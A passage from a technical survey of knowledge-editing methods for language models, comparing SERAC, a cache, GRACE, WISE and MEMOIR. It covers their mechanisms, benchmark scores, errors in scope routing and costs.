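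Retrieve-and-prompt uses the same classifier as SERAC but puts the retrieved edit into the base model's prompt instead of using a counterfactual model. Its low scores show that training a model to use retrieved edits mattered a great deal here. They are weaker evidence about prompting today, because these base models were small and had not been trained to follow instructions. Systems such as the one in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) retrieve edits for much more capable models.

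Mitchell and colleagues describe every editor except SERAC as close to random guessing on fact-checking. But SERAC also had the highest drawdown on this test, at 0.051 compared with 0.002 for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning preserved nearly every other answer mainly because it changed so little.

ConvSent needs a different score, since there is no single correct reply. Let l₊ be the edited model's average log-probability per token on sample replies with the requested sentiment, and l₋ the same for replies with the opposite sentiment. Edit success is

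σ(l₊ − l₋) × min(1, exp(l₊ − l₊ of the base model))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first factor rewards the right sentiment, and the second penalizes replies that drift off the topic. An editor that did nothing would average 0.5 if the test requested each sentiment equally often for the same topics, so MEND's 0.494 amounts to no useful editing. SERAC's 0.991 is impressive, but the score does not check whether a reply makes sense. Asked about vaccines after an edit requesting a positive view, one of SERAC's sample replies began: "i think that they are a good thing. i don't agree with them".

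### Where the errors come from

Because SERAC's parts are separate, Mitchell and colleagues could measure each one alone. They did this for QA-hard and fact-checking.

| Test inputs | Classifier accuracy | Counterfactual model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| QA-hard, easy in-scope | 0.985 | 0.996 |
| QA-hard, hard in-scope | 0.855 | 0.987 |
| QA-hard, easy out-of-scope | 0.996 | 0.123 |
| QA-hard, hard out-of-scope | 0.967 | 0.042 |
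| Fact-checking, in-scope | 0.909 | 0.875 |
| Fact-checking, easy out-of-scope | 0.993 | not measured |
| Fact-checking, hard out-of-scope | 0.706 | not measured |

On hard questions, the classifier fails more often than the counterfactual model. It missed 14.5% of the hard in-scope questions in QA-hard, so the base model answered them from its old knowledge. When the counterfactual model received such questions, it got only 1.3% wrong. On fact-checking, the classifier wrongly matched an edit to 29.4% of the hard out-of-scope claims. The average drawdown was low (0.051) despite these errors, probably because most of the out-of-scope claims were easy and the two models can give the same true-or-false label by chance.

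The 96.7% accuracy on QA-hard's out-of-scope questions also needs some caution. To build these questions, Mitchell and colleagues took the 100 nearest neighbours of each edited question and discarded the closest 50, in case some were rephrasings. This was a sensible way to avoid wrong labels, but it probably removed many of the most confusing questions, like the one about the deputy prime minister. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, found a related gap in three common test sets, which never reward a router for declining to apply an edit.

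With DistilBERT (a compact version of BERT) as the underlying network, switching the classifier from embeddings to cross-attention raised edit success on QA-hard from 0.921 to 0.983 and cut drawdown from 0.029 to 0.009. On fact-checking, drawdown fell from 0.247 to 0.074. Replacing DistilBERT with the larger BERT-base made much less difference. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that embeddings have trouble with numbers. For example, sentences reporting 105,000 and 111,000 coronavirus deaths in the United States may differ only in the number, which a fixed-length embedding may lose.

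### What a list of edits makes possible

Adding an edit to the list does not change those already there. Mitchell and colleagues tested batches of up to 75 edits on QA, and SERAC lost almost no performance. At 75 edits, MEND and Editable Neural Networks had more drawdown than edit success. MEND did much better at that batch size in the 2021 paper, but the experiment there used a different model, trained a separate editor for each batch size, and counted only lost accuracy as drawdown.

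Others have also found SERAC stable. In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported that SERAC handled batches of up to 100 edits, the most their hardware allowed for it, without trouble. It also stayed stable under sequential editing, whereas MEND's performance had dropped sharply by the tenth edit. *MMKE-Bench* (2025), which tests the editing of models that answer questions about images, found that fine-tuned models lost earlier edits as later ones accumulated, while SERAC kept them.

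The order of the edits makes no difference either. Applying 75 edits one at a time produces the same list, and so the same system, as applying them together. Editors that change weights don't guarantee this. But ignoring order is a problem for facts that change repeatedly. When Liz Truss replaced Boris Johnson as prime minister in September 2022, an operator who simply added a new edit would have had two entries for the same question. SERAC picks the edit with the higher score, regardless of which is newer, so the operator would have had to find and delete the old entry.

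A trained SERAC editor can serve more than one base model because it never uses the base model's weights or gradients. Mitchell and colleagues moved one editor between T5 models of different sizes without retraining it, and edit success stayed above 0.99 on QA and above 0.92 on QA-hard. They write that the editor can also move between architectures, although this experiment covered only the T5 family. The result is almost inevitable, because the counterfactual model answers the in-scope questions whatever the base model is. For the same reason, a stronger base model does not improve those answers.

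Finally, an edit can be a description of behaviour, as in ConvSent, because the counterfactual model can learn to follow any text that its training covers. MEND, by contrast, needs a target output to compute a gradient. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this flexibility is also dangerous, because a government could require a company to edit its chatbot to give propaganda on chosen topics, and a reusable editor would make it easy to do the same to each new model.

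### The cost of the extra machinery

SERAC must be trained on a set of practice edits with labelled in-scope and out-of-scope questions. *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2023) trained it on between 100 and 10,000 examples for a Chinese version of LLaMA 2, and its reliability, generalization and portability typically rose with the number of examples. Yao and colleagues needed over 36 hours on three GPUs to train SERAC, compared with over seven hours for MEND.

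After training, SERAC's main overhead is the memory for two additional models. The table shows what Mitchell and colleagues measured for one answer with ten edits on the list.

| Task | Base model alone | SERAC, out-of-scope input | SERAC, in-scope input |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA | 87 ms, 2.96 GB | 92 ms, 3.47 GB | 31 ms, 3.46 GB |
| Fact-checking | 7 ms, 0.44 GB | 19 ms, 1.18 GB | 19 ms, 1.18 GB |
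| ConvSent | 182 ms, 0.38 GB | 183 ms, 1.00 GB | 185 ms, 1.01 GB |

SERAC answers in-scope QA questions faster than the base model because it uses T5-small, which is much smaller than T5-large. Fact-checking is slower because it uses the cross-attention classifier, and ten edits add 12 milliseconds. If that delay grew in proportion to the number of edits, a thousand edits would add 1.2 seconds to every input, including those unrelated to any edit.

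Published timings for SERAC edits vary widely. Yao and colleagues made ten edits to GPT-J in five to seven seconds, whereas *Learning to Edit* (2024) reports about 27 seconds for ten edits to a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024), 100 edits to a LLaMA 2 of the same size took 84 seconds with SERAC, 137 with MEND and nearly 17 minutes with ROME. The differences between studies probably reflect the software and hardware more than the method, since a SERAC edit only adds text to a list.

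Each stored edit takes up about 3 kilobytes, so a million edits would need roughly 3 gigabytes, about as much as the T5-large base model. The list has no size limit and would keep growing under continuous editing. Mitchell and colleagues propose emptying it from time to time by distillation, in which a copy of the base model learns to reproduce the answers of the whole SERAC system and then replaces the base model. They did not test this. It would also give up much of what the list provides, because the edits would be in shared weights, where they could affect other answers and the operator could no longer delete them one by one.

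### When a second model answers

SERAC's most serious weakness follows from its design, which divides questions between two models that do not share knowledge. Suppose a user asks what year the UK prime minister was born. If the classifier matches this question to the edit about Johnson, the counterfactual model has to supply his year of birth, even though the base model is much more likely to have stored it. If the classifier finds no match, the base model answers with Theresa May's year of birth. The correct answer requires both the edit and the base model's background knowledge, but SERAC never combines them.

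A model can answer QA-hard's implied and true-or-false questions from the text of the edit alone. The counterfactual model's accuracy of 0.987 therefore shows that it can reason about an edit it has just read, but not how much else it knows.

Yao and colleagues came closer to measuring this. They ran SERAC on GPT-J, which has six billion weights, with a counterfactual model of 162 million. On the standard CounterFact measures, SERAC scored 99.8% for reliability, 99.4% for generalization and 98.9% for locality. They then tested portability on questions built from zsRE. Some questions replaced the subject with an alias, others reversed the relation, and others required one more fact. For example, after an edit giving Watts Humphrey's university as Michigan, the model must name the city where he lived as a student.

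| Method, on GPT-J | Alias | Reversed relation | One further fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 17.8% | 1.3% | 5.5% |
| MEND | 42.5% | 0.0% | 11.3% |
| ROME | 37.4% | 46.4% | 50.9% |
| Edit and worked examples in the prompt | 88.8% | 93.0% | 55.4% |

The last column is the most relevant to the division of knowledge. For these questions, Yao and colleagues kept only cases where the base model already had the missing fact among its top ten guesses. GPT-J answered more than half of them correctly when the edit was in its prompt. SERAC, which had the same base model available, answered one in eighteen correctly. Yao and colleagues blame both the classifier's accuracy and the second model's limited abilities, but their results do not show how much each contributed.

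In the other columns, different parts of SERAC seem to have failed on different questions. The classifier probably caused most of the alias failures, because the correct answer to an alias question is the answer in the edit, and the counterfactual model reliably gives that answer for ordinary rephrasings. The 1.3% on reversed relations is harder to explain, since SERAC did well on implied questions in QA-hard. The difference probably comes from the training data, because QA-hard's practice edits included implied questions, whereas the standard zsRE practice edits contain rephrasings. PropMEND, which edits by changing weights, showed the same dependence on training questions.

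Yao and colleagues also found that SERAC's locality score was only 39.2% when they placed the edited fact in front of an unrelated question, presumably because the classifier was responding to the edit's words in the input. A user could trigger the same error by mentioning an edited fact and then changing the subject within the same message.

SERAC also has trouble with questions that need two edits, because it uses at most one edit per question. Suppose one edit changes who is prime minister and another records who that person is married to. A question about the prime minister's spouse needs both, but the counterfactual model receives only one. Mitchell and colleagues chose this limit to reduce interference between edits. None of their four tests includes a question that needs two edits, so they did not measure how the limit affects such questions.

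An experiment by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *ManiEdit* suggests that a larger second model, though it might know more, does not by itself solve the problem for long answers. They gave SERAC a one-billion-parameter counterfactual model and used it to make 500 edits to an eight-billion-parameter Llama, each a passage of text instead of a short answer. They scored the replies by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the target passage's wording appears in the reply in the right order. On UnKEBench, a set of such passages, SERAC scored 27.9 on the original questions, 26.9 on rephrasings and 22.0 on questions about details. ManiEdit, their own weight-changing method, scored 37.3, 35.6 and 32.3.

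The small gap between SERAC's first two scores probably does not reflect good generalization. GRACE gives the base model's original answer when an input matches no stored activation, and it scored 25.4 on the same rephrasings. If most of those inputs matched none, the unedited model would also score about 25, and SERAC's edits would have had little effect on its output. The experiment does not show whether the classifier missed the questions or the second model failed to reproduce the passages.

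## GRACE: a codebook inside one layer

Mitchell and colleagues first described Lookup in an appendix to the 2021 MEND paper, where they call it caching. It requires no training, and it outscored MEND on simple questions in the SERAC experiments. Lookup stores an answer and a final-layer activation for each edited question, then returns that answer whenever an input's final-layer activation falls within a fixed distance of the stored one.

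The cache works only if that distance is set correctly. For each task, Mitchell and colleagues chose a threshold that gave about the same drawdown as MEND, then tested half and double that value. Each cell in the table gives edit success, then accuracy drawdown. FEVER is a set of true-or-false claims.

| Editor | FEVER | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Cache, half the threshold | 0.70 / <0.001 | 0.70 / <0.001 |
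| Cache, chosen threshold | 0.96 / <0.001 | >0.99 / 0.002 |
| Cache, twice the threshold | >0.99 / 0.250 | 1.00 / 0.220 |
| MEND | >0.99 / <0.001 | 0.98 / 0.002 |

Halving the threshold cut edit success to 0.70 on both tasks. An exact repeat of an edited question always matches, so the drop came entirely from rephrasings. Doubling the threshold matched nearly every rephrasing but lowered accuracy by 22 to 25 points, because the cache now gave stored answers to unrelated questions. The best threshold was 6.5 on FEVER and 3 on zsRE. When the task was to continue a Wikipedia passage, edit success was at most 0.002 at all three thresholds. These passages were about ten times as long as the questions, and Mitchell and colleagues attribute the failure to distracting text in them.

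GRACE (General Retrieval Adaptors for Continual Editing) also matches inputs by distance, but it gives each stored edit its own threshold, which it adjusts as more edits arrive. Hartvigsen and colleagues first described it in 2022 and published it in 2023. They designed it for an operator who has only a stream of errors and the right answer to each. MEND and SERAC must also be trained on practice edits, with rephrasings and unrelated questions. Hartvigsen and colleagues argue that this data is often expensive to collect, and that a model's original training data is often proprietary or too large to use.

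### Key, value and radius

GRACE attaches a codebook to a single layer of the base model. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius ε. The key is the activation that entered the layer when the model processed the edited question. The value is a new activation that replaces the layer's output. The radius sets how close another input's activation must be to the key for the replacement to happen.

Let h be the activation entering the layer for some new input, and let k be the nearest key in the codebook, with value v and radius ε. Then

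- if the distance from h to k is less than ε, the layer's output is v;
- otherwise, the output is whatever the layer would normally compute from h.

The distance is Euclidean, or straight-line, distance in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Hartvigsen and colleagues call the second case deferral, because GRACE defers to the original layer, and they call ε the deferral radius. Only the nearest key counts, so an input just outside the small radius of its nearest key gets the base model's output, even if it lies within the wide radius of a key further away.

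A layer produces one activation for each token, so GRACE also needs a rule for which activation to read and which to replace. In models that generate text, it reads the activation at the last token of the prompt and replaces only the output at that token. These models process text from left to right, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt. For classification, GRACE copies the value to every token, which gives the value strong control over the output and makes it easier to learn. Hartvigsen and colleagues compared the options on a small T5 model. Replacing only the last token worked best in an early block of layers, mainly because it did the least harm to other answers. It worked worst in a late block, but few edits there succeeded with any option.

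GRACE learns the value by gradient descent. The value starts as random numbers or as a copy of the layer's normal output. GRACE runs the edited question through the model with the value in place, computes the same loss as fine-tuning, and uses the gradient to update only the value. It repeats this for up to 100 steps. In the small T5 model, this means adjusting 512 numbers while 60 million weights stay frozen.

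The later layers then have to turn the new activation into the words "Boris Johnson", whereas the cache bypasses the model and returns stored text. GRACE can still produce longer answers. *Lifelong model editing in large language models* (2023), a Microsoft Research post by members of the GRACE team, gives an example in which one stored value was enough for GPT-2 XL to reproduce a full Wikipedia sentence about the guitarist Brian Hughes. But gradient descent sometimes fails to find a value that works, especially in late layers. The codebook then contains an entry for the question, but the model still answers it wrongly.

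### Adding, expanding and splitting

When an edit arrives, GRACE finds the nearest existing key and measures the distance d to it. That key has radius ε, and new entries start with radius ε₀. There are three possibilities.

1. If d is greater than ε + ε₀, the two regions would not overlap, so GRACE adds a new entry with radius ε₀. It does the same if the codebook is empty.
2. If the regions would overlap and the answers are the same, GRACE expands the existing entry's radius to cover the new question and adds no entry.
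3. If the regions would overlap and the answers differ, GRACE splits the space between them. It sets the existing radius to d/2 and adds a new entry, also with radius d/2, so that the two regions just touch.

A two-dimensional example with invented positions shows what a split does. Suppose the initial radius is 1 and the Boris Johnson edit has its key at (0, 0). The operator then corrects the model to answer "Dominic Raab" to the question "Who is the UK deputy PM?", whose activation is at (1.5, 0). The distance of 1.5 is less than 1 + 1 and the answers differ, so GRACE splits and sets both radii to 0.75.

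| Question | Distance from Johnson key | Distance from Raab key | Answer before split | Answer after split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Britain's prime minister? at (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1.0 | Boris Johnson | Boris Johnson |
| Who is the UK PM? at (0, 0.9) | 0.9 | 1.75 | Boris Johnson | Theresa May |
| Who is Britain's PM? at (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0.6 | Boris Johnson | Dominic Raab |

Before the split, the Johnson entry covered all three questions. Afterwards, "Who is the UK PM?" falls outside both regions and gets the base model's old answer again. "Who is Britain's PM?" is just as far from the Johnson key, but in the direction of the Raab key, so it now gets the Raab entry's answer, which is also wrong.

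The split shrinks the Johnson region in every direction, although the conflict is in only one. GRACE could have left both radii at 1, because the nearest-key rule would still have assigned each input in the overlap to one entry, and "Who is the UK PM?" would have kept its new answer. The smaller radius is still a reasonable precaution. Two keys 1.5 apart with different answers are evidence that answers change quickly in this part of the space, so a wide region around either key is more likely to include questions the edit shouldn't affect.

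Expanding an entry can cause a worse problem later, because shrinking its radius again can undo an earlier edit without changing any weight or stored value. Suppose the operator had corrected "Who heads the British government?", at (−1.8, 0), before making the Raab edit. The answer is the same, so GRACE would have widened the Johnson radius to at least 1.8 and stored no new key. The question about the deputy, at a distance of 1.5, would then fall inside the region and get the answer "Boris Johnson". Once the operator corrected that, the split would cut the Johnson radius to 0.75, and "Who heads the British government?" would again get the answer "Theresa May", despite the earlier correction.

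### Three long sequences of edits

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on three streams of real errors, one edit at a time. After the last edit, they measured test retention, which is how well the system performs on the base model's original test data, and edit retention, which is how well it performs on all the edits. Test retention corresponds to the accuracy version of drawdown.

The question-answering stream had 200 zsRE questions in five wordings each, making 1,000 edits to a T5 model with 60 million weights. Before editing, the model's F1 score (a measure of word overlap between its answer and the correct one) was 0.72 on its original questions and 0.31 on the zsRE questions.

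The next stream used a BERT model with 110 million weights that sorts US Supreme Court cases by topic. The model's training data covered cases up to 1982 and deliberately merged some topics, counting First Amendment and due process cases as civil rights and union cases as economic activity. The stream contained 931 cases up to 2009 with the topics separated again, so the edits had to teach distinctions missing from the training labels. Before editing, the model was 99% accurate on the retention test, which used cases from 1982 to 1991, and 55% accurate on the stream.

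The table gives results at the end of both streams. Defer is an editor inspired by SERAC, and Memory is a variant of GRACE that blends 50 stored activations instead of picking one.

| Editor | zsRE test retention | zsRE edit retention | Court test retention | Court edit retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuning, with retraining on past edits | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
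| MEND | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Defer | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Memory | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| GRACE | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

GRACE was the only editor to do well on both measures in both streams. Periodic retraining retained slightly more edits but hurt performance on the original task much more. On zsRE, Defer scored the same as the unedited model on both measures, so it had probably changed almost nothing, which would explain its apparently perfect locality.

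Hartvigsen and colleagues edited only the cases in the court stream that the current system got wrong, so the number of edits is also a count of errors. An unedited model with 55% accuracy would have made about 419 errors. GRACE needed 381 edits, the fewest of any method, so some of its edits must have corrected later cases. MEND needed 672, so its edits were causing new errors.

GRACE's test retention on the court cases fell from 0.99 to 0.81, although the base weights never changed. Some cases from the 1980s must have fallen inside the regions around edited ones. Part of the loss may come from the labels. The labels on the retention cases probably followed the old, merged topics, since the model could hardly have scored 99% on them otherwise. If so, an edit that correctly moved a similar First Amendment case out of civil rights would count as an error.

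For the third stream, Hartvigsen and colleagues took 238 short biographies that GPT-3 had written and human annotators had checked sentence by sentence. Each of the 1,392 edits replaces an inaccurate sentence with the sentence at the same position in the person's Wikipedia entry. The researchers edited GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, because GPT-3 was not open to editing. GPT-2 XL assigned low probability even to the accurate sentences, so they first fine-tuned it on those sentences mixed with ordinary web text. Scores are perplexities, so lower is better.

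| Editor | Ordinary web text | Corrected sentences | Sentences already accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 15.98 | 132.7 | 8.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 1,449.3 | 28.14 | 107.76 |
| MEND | 1,369.8 | 1,754.9 | 2,902.5 |
| Defer | 8,183.7 | 133.3 | 10.04 |
| ROME | 30.28 | 103.82 | 14.02 |
| Memory | 25.47 | 79.30 | 10.07 |
| GRACE | 15.84 | 7.14 | 10.00 |

GRACE's advantage was clearest here. It made the corrected sentences far more probable and left the model's perplexity on web text essentially unchanged. Fine-tuning also taught the model many of the corrections, but it raised that perplexity about ninetyfold. An edit took GRACE 0.13 seconds on average, half as long as fine-tuning and about a fifth as long as MEND or ROME.

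MEND and Defer both ran without the auxiliary data they were designed to use, so their results need a large caveat. MEND's editor had to learn from the errors one at a time while editing the model, instead of being trained in advance.

Defer differs even more from the original SERAC. It adds two single-layer networks inside the base model, one to estimate whether to override the layer and the other to produce the replacement activation. Both train on the errors as they arrive, so neither sees examples of questions to leave alone. Defer also lacks SERAC's list of edits, so each new error changes the same two networks and can overwrite what they learned from earlier errors. Yao and colleagues, who trained SERAC as intended, found it stable under sequential editing. GRACE's lead over Defer is therefore not evidence that it would beat SERAC. The comparison does support the narrower conclusion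 that GRACE was much the best of these options for an operator who has only a stream of corrections.

Memory's failure helps explain why. Like GRACE, it replaces the output of one layer with stored activations and leaves the base weights frozen. But it blends all its stored activations for every input and trains them together, so a new edit can disturb old ones. In GRACE, training one value has no effect on the others. Memory had only 50 slots, but Hartvigsen and colleagues found in early trials that adding more did not help, so a lack of slots probably doesn't explain its failure.

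### How large the codebook grows

By the end of the zsRE stream, GRACE's codebook had 137 entries for 1,000 edits. The court stream ended with 252 entries for 381 edits, and the biography stream with 1,341 for 1,392. Edits can share an entry only if they have the same answer, and almost every biography edit has a different sentence as its answer, so few of them could share. The biography test therefore shows that GRACE can memorize a long series of corrections, but it doesn't show whether GRACE can generalize from them.

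On zsRE, one entry covered five wordings of a question about the war in which Carlos W. Colby fought, all with the answer "American Civil War". Another covered five questions about the Queen Victoria Building and returned the name of its architect, George McRae. One of those questions, "Who was the Queen Victoria Building designed for?", is about the client, but zsRE lists it as a rephrasing, so the test counts the architect's name as correct.

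Each zsRE entry covered 7.3 edits on average, but each question had only five wordings, so many entries must have covered more than one question. For example, one entry might cover questions about the voices of two different singers who are both sopranos. Sharing an entry saves space, but a region wide enough to include both questions may well include one about a tenor, which GRACE would answer wrongly until someone reported the error and it split the region.

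Each entry stores a key, a value and a radius. For the small T5 model that is 1,024 + 512 + 1 = 1,537 numbers, so the 137 entries held 210,569 numbers, or 0.35% of the model's size. Searching the codebook also takes time, and the same model took 1.32 times as long to answer with GRACE attached. This slowdown stayed constant as the codebook grew to about 4,500 entries, because a graphics processor can compare an input with every key at once, and it should remain so until the codebook no longer fits in memory.

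### Layer, radius and held-out rephrasings

The retention scores above come from inputs GRACE had already seen as edits or from the original test data. To measure generalization, Hartvigsen and colleagues randomly split ten wordings of each of 1,000 zsRE questions into edits and held-out rephrasings. They made 3,000 edits to the small T5 model, varying the initial radius and the block of layers that held the codebook.

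Microsoft Research reports that with an initial radius of 0.1, the model kept its original F1 score of 0.72 whichever block held the codebook, but blocks 0, 2 and 4 each needed about 2,000 entries. With an initial radius of 3.0, blocks 2 and 4 needed only about 800 entries and did much better on held-out rephrasings, but edit retention fell from nearly 1.0 to around 0.9. The original F1 score also fell, most of all in block 0, where it ended below 0.70.

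The drop in edit retention fits the worked example. A larger initial radius means more expansions, and each expansion leaves an edited question without its own key, so a later split can lose that edit.

In block 6, by contrast, GRACE used a new entry for every edit, even with a radius of 3.0, and did poorly on held-out rephrasings. Two wordings of a question were evidently further apart there than in the middle blocks, so a radius that was more than large enough for block 4 was much too small. GRACE adjusts its radii after edits begin, but someone still has to choose the layer and the initial radius, and the right radius depends on the layer, much as the cache's threshold depended on the task. Hartvigsen and colleagues suggest rebuilding the codebook periodically or tuning the radius on outside data, a kind of resource GRACE was supposed to do without.

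In a separate run, Hartvigsen and colleagues placed the codebook in block 4 with an initial radius of 0.1, passed 1,000 inputs through the editor and ended with 547 entries. About 60% of the held-out rephrasings fell within the radius of some key, and these mostly got the right answer. The other 40% matched no key, so the base model answered them as it would have without the edit. Most failures to generalize at this setting therefore left the old error in place without adding a new one.

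All of these rephrasing tests used a model with 60 million weights. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) tested GRACE on models with 7 to 32 billion weights and found that it kept a locality score of 1.00 but generalized to only 1–6% of rephrasings.

### Reading and deleting entries

The codebook is separate from the base model, so an operator can take it out and examine it. Hartvigsen and colleagues examined it after each edit in a sequence and recorded which held-out questions fell within each key's radius. An operator could use the same method to find an entry that has grown too wide, or to trace a strange answer back to the edit that caused it. MEND's edits can't be inspected this way because they are sums of weight changes spread over several matrices. Hartvigsen and colleagues also see the ability to inspect the codebook as a safeguard against misuse. Someone could use any editor to make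 a model more hateful, but such an edit is easier to find in a codebook than in altered weights.

Deleting an entry restores the base model's behaviour for every input that only this entry covered. But an operator can only delete whole entries, and in the zsRE test an entry stood for 7.3 edits on average. To undo one of those edits, the operator would have to delete the entry and redo the others. Microsoft Research's claim that any edit can be undone at any time is therefore slightly too strong.

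Deleting an entry also leaves the neighbouring radii unchanged. If the operator in the worked example removed the Raab entry, the Johnson radius would stay at 0.75, and "Who is the UK PM?" would still get the answer "Theresa May". To restore the earlier codebook, the operator would need a copy from before the Raab edit or a record of every change to the radii.

Unlike SERAC's list of edits, a codebook also works with only one model. Its keys and values are activations from a particular layer, so they would be useless in a model with different weights. When a company retrains its model, it has to learn the entries again. This matters less if GRACE is used as Hartvigsen and colleagues propose, to fix urgent errors between large retrainings.

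### The second-to-last pandemic

Hartvigsen and colleagues name one limitation, which they call implication, that better radii would not remove. If an edit changes the model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID, it does not update the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic, which should now be swine flu.

The deferral rule explains why. If the question about the second-to-last pandemic falls outside the radius, the base model answers it and names whichever pandemic it placed before swine flu. If the question falls inside, GRACE replaces the layer's output with a value trained to produce "COVID", so the model will probably give that answer. Both answers are wrong, so changing the radius only changes which wrong answer the model gives.

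GRACE may have an advantage over SERAC on such questions because its value passes through the base model's remaining layers, which could in principle combine it with other facts the model has learned. But training optimizes the value only to make "COVID" probable after a single question, whether or not the later layers can use it to work out anything else. Multi-hop tests measure this kind of failure by asking questions that need an edited fact as one step in the reasoning.

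## WISE, MEMOIR and HoReN: getting stored edits to answer rephrased questions

On current language models, GRACE hardly ever matches a rephrased question to its edit. In tests by Fang and colleagues on two Llama models and a Qwen model, its locality stayed at 1.00 but its generalization was only 0.01 to 0.06.

WISE, MEMOIR and HoReN try to make stored edits work on rephrased questions without giving up GRACE's locality. All three keep the base weights frozen. WISE and MEMOIR store edits in a side memory, an extra weight matrix that the model uses only for inputs that seem to concern an edit. HoReN keeps GRACE's codebook but changes how it compares a question with the stored keys.

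### Why GRACE generalized on T5 but not on Llama

The rephrasing tests that Hartvigsen and colleagues ran were easier than the later ones. They put the codebook in a small T5 model's encoder, which reads the whole question before the model writes anything. The Llama and Qwen models in the later tests have no encoder, so GRACE takes its key from the last token of the question. The earlier edits also included several wordings of each question, so a region could expand to cover more ways of asking it, while in the later tests each fact usually comes in only one wording.

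Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, attribute this failure to that last token, suggesting that its activation in a model of this kind is a poor summary of what the question means. They tried initial radii of 1, 3, 10 and 500 on LLaMA-2, and generalization was low every time. Larger radii did not help because when two edits conflict, GRACE resets their radii, regardless of earlier size, to half the distance between their keys. If the keys are 8 apart, a radius of 500 drops to 4 at the second edit, and a rephrasing then matches only if it is within 4 of its key.

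The choice of layer may also matter. Fang and colleagues put the codebook at layer 29 of 32 in their Llama models, and a late block had also generalized badly in T5. But HoReN reads its keys at the same layer and matches most rephrasings correctly, so the layer contains the information needed to match them.

Published generalization scores for GRACE differ a lot. *MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.37 after 1,000 edits to the same Llama model on which Fang and colleagues found 0.02. The higher score may not reflect any generalization, because when a rephrasing matches no stored edit, the base model answers it and is sometimes at least partly right. In the WISE experiments, LLaMA-2 scored 0.36 on the edit questions before any editing, and GRACE's generalization score after one edit was also 0.36. After 1,000 edits, GRACE's score was 0.08. If that is comparable with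 the unedited model's 0.36, some rephrasings must have been matching the wrong entries.

### WISE: a second copy of one matrix

WISE makes a copy of one weight matrix in a late feed-forward layer and writes every edit into the copy. Let W be the original matrix, W′ the copy, and a(x) the activation that enters this part of the layer for an input x. The router computes

Δ(x) = ‖(W′ − W) · a(x)‖

This is the length of the difference between the two matrices' outputs, so it measures how much the edits would change the layer's output for this input. The layer uses W′ if Δ(x) is above a threshold and W otherwise. Before the first edit, the matrices are identical, so Δ is zero for every input.

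Ordinary fine-tuning of W′ would not reliably make Δ large for edited questions and small for others, so Wang, Li and colleagues add a routing loss. Each training step compares the edited question x_edit with an unrelated text x_out:

L_route = max(0, Δ(x_out) − 5) + max(0, 20 − Δ(x_edit)) + max(0, 10 − [Δ(x_edit) − Δ(x_out)])

The first term penalizes an unrelated text that scores above 5, the second penalizes an edited question that scores below 20, and the third penalizes a gap of less than 10 between the two scores. If the edited question scores 14 and the unrelated text scores 8, the terms are 3, 6 and 4, for a loss of 13. The third term can be positive only while at least one of the others is, because once both reach zero the scores are at least 15 apart.

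The full training loss adds L_route to the usual −log p(new answer | question). WISE also trains on each question with short random text in front of it, so that the edit still works when other text comes before the question. Without these prefixes, generalization after 1,000 edits was 0.17 lower. Unlike GRACE, WISE needs unrelated text, but it doesn't need a separate training phase or a set of practice edits.

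WISE sets its threshold to the lowest Δ that any edit had when WISE wrote it. The threshold can therefore only fall as edits arrive, and one badly fitted edit could lower it for every input. This did not happen in the tests by Wang, Li and colleagues, where nearly all unrelated questions scored below 10 and locality was 1.00 after 1,000 edits to LLaMA-2. Removing the routing loss lowered locality to 0.72 but raised reliability from 0.77 to 0.84 and generalization from 0.72 to 0.79, so the loss protects unrelated answers but makes some edits fail.

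### Sharding and merging

All the edits in W′ share one matrix, so they can overwrite one another, as successive edits to the base weights do. WISE reduces this by dividing the edits into groups (shards). Each shard has its own copy of the side memory, and its edits can change only a random 20% of the weights. In LLaMA-2 the matrix has about 45 million weights, so each shard can change about 9 million. The weights that two shards can change overlap in about 4% of the matrix (0.2 × 0.2), or 1.8 million weights.

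WISE then merges the copies with Ties-Merging, an existing technique that discards the smallest changes, chooses a positive or negative direction for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. If one shard raised a weight by 0.6 and another lowered it by 0.2, a plain average would be +0.2, which weakens the first change and reverses the second. Ties-Merging keeps the +0.6 and discards the second shard's change to that weight. In a test with 100 edits, Ties-Merging gave a reliability of 0.85, compared with 0.63 for plain averaging.

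Some overlap between shards helps. With five shards of 20% each, reliability after 1,000 edits was 0.64 when the shards shared no weights and 0.73 when their weights overlapped at random. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the shared weights act as anchors for the merge.

WISE largely solves the problem of rephrasings, but it fails to retain some of the edits themselves. On LLaMA-2, its generalization was only five points below its reliability after 1,000 edits, while GRACE's was 85 points below. Many of WISE's errors are partly correct answers. After an edit naming Aki Kaurismäki as the designer of Lahti Town Hall, the model answered "Wime Kaurismäki" to both the edited question and its rephrasing. In another case, it answered a rephrasing correctly after failing on the exact question.

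Wang, Li and colleagues also built a version that keeps several side memories and uses the one with the highest Δ. After 3,000 edits, it picked the right memory only about 60% of the time. Training each new memory to stay inactive on a sample of older edits raised this to nearly 88%. Even when the researchers chose the right memory themselves, reliability was 0.75, so about a quarter of the edits failed for some other reason.

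### MEMOIR: a sparse set of columns for each edit

MEMOIR also has a side memory, but each edit can write to only some of its columns. The layer's output for an edited question is

W · a + V · (m ⊙ a)

where W is the frozen original matrix and V is the side memory, which starts with every weight at zero. The mask m is a list of zeros and ones. Where it has a zero, it removes that entry of the activation a, so the matching column of V has no effect on the output and training does not change it.

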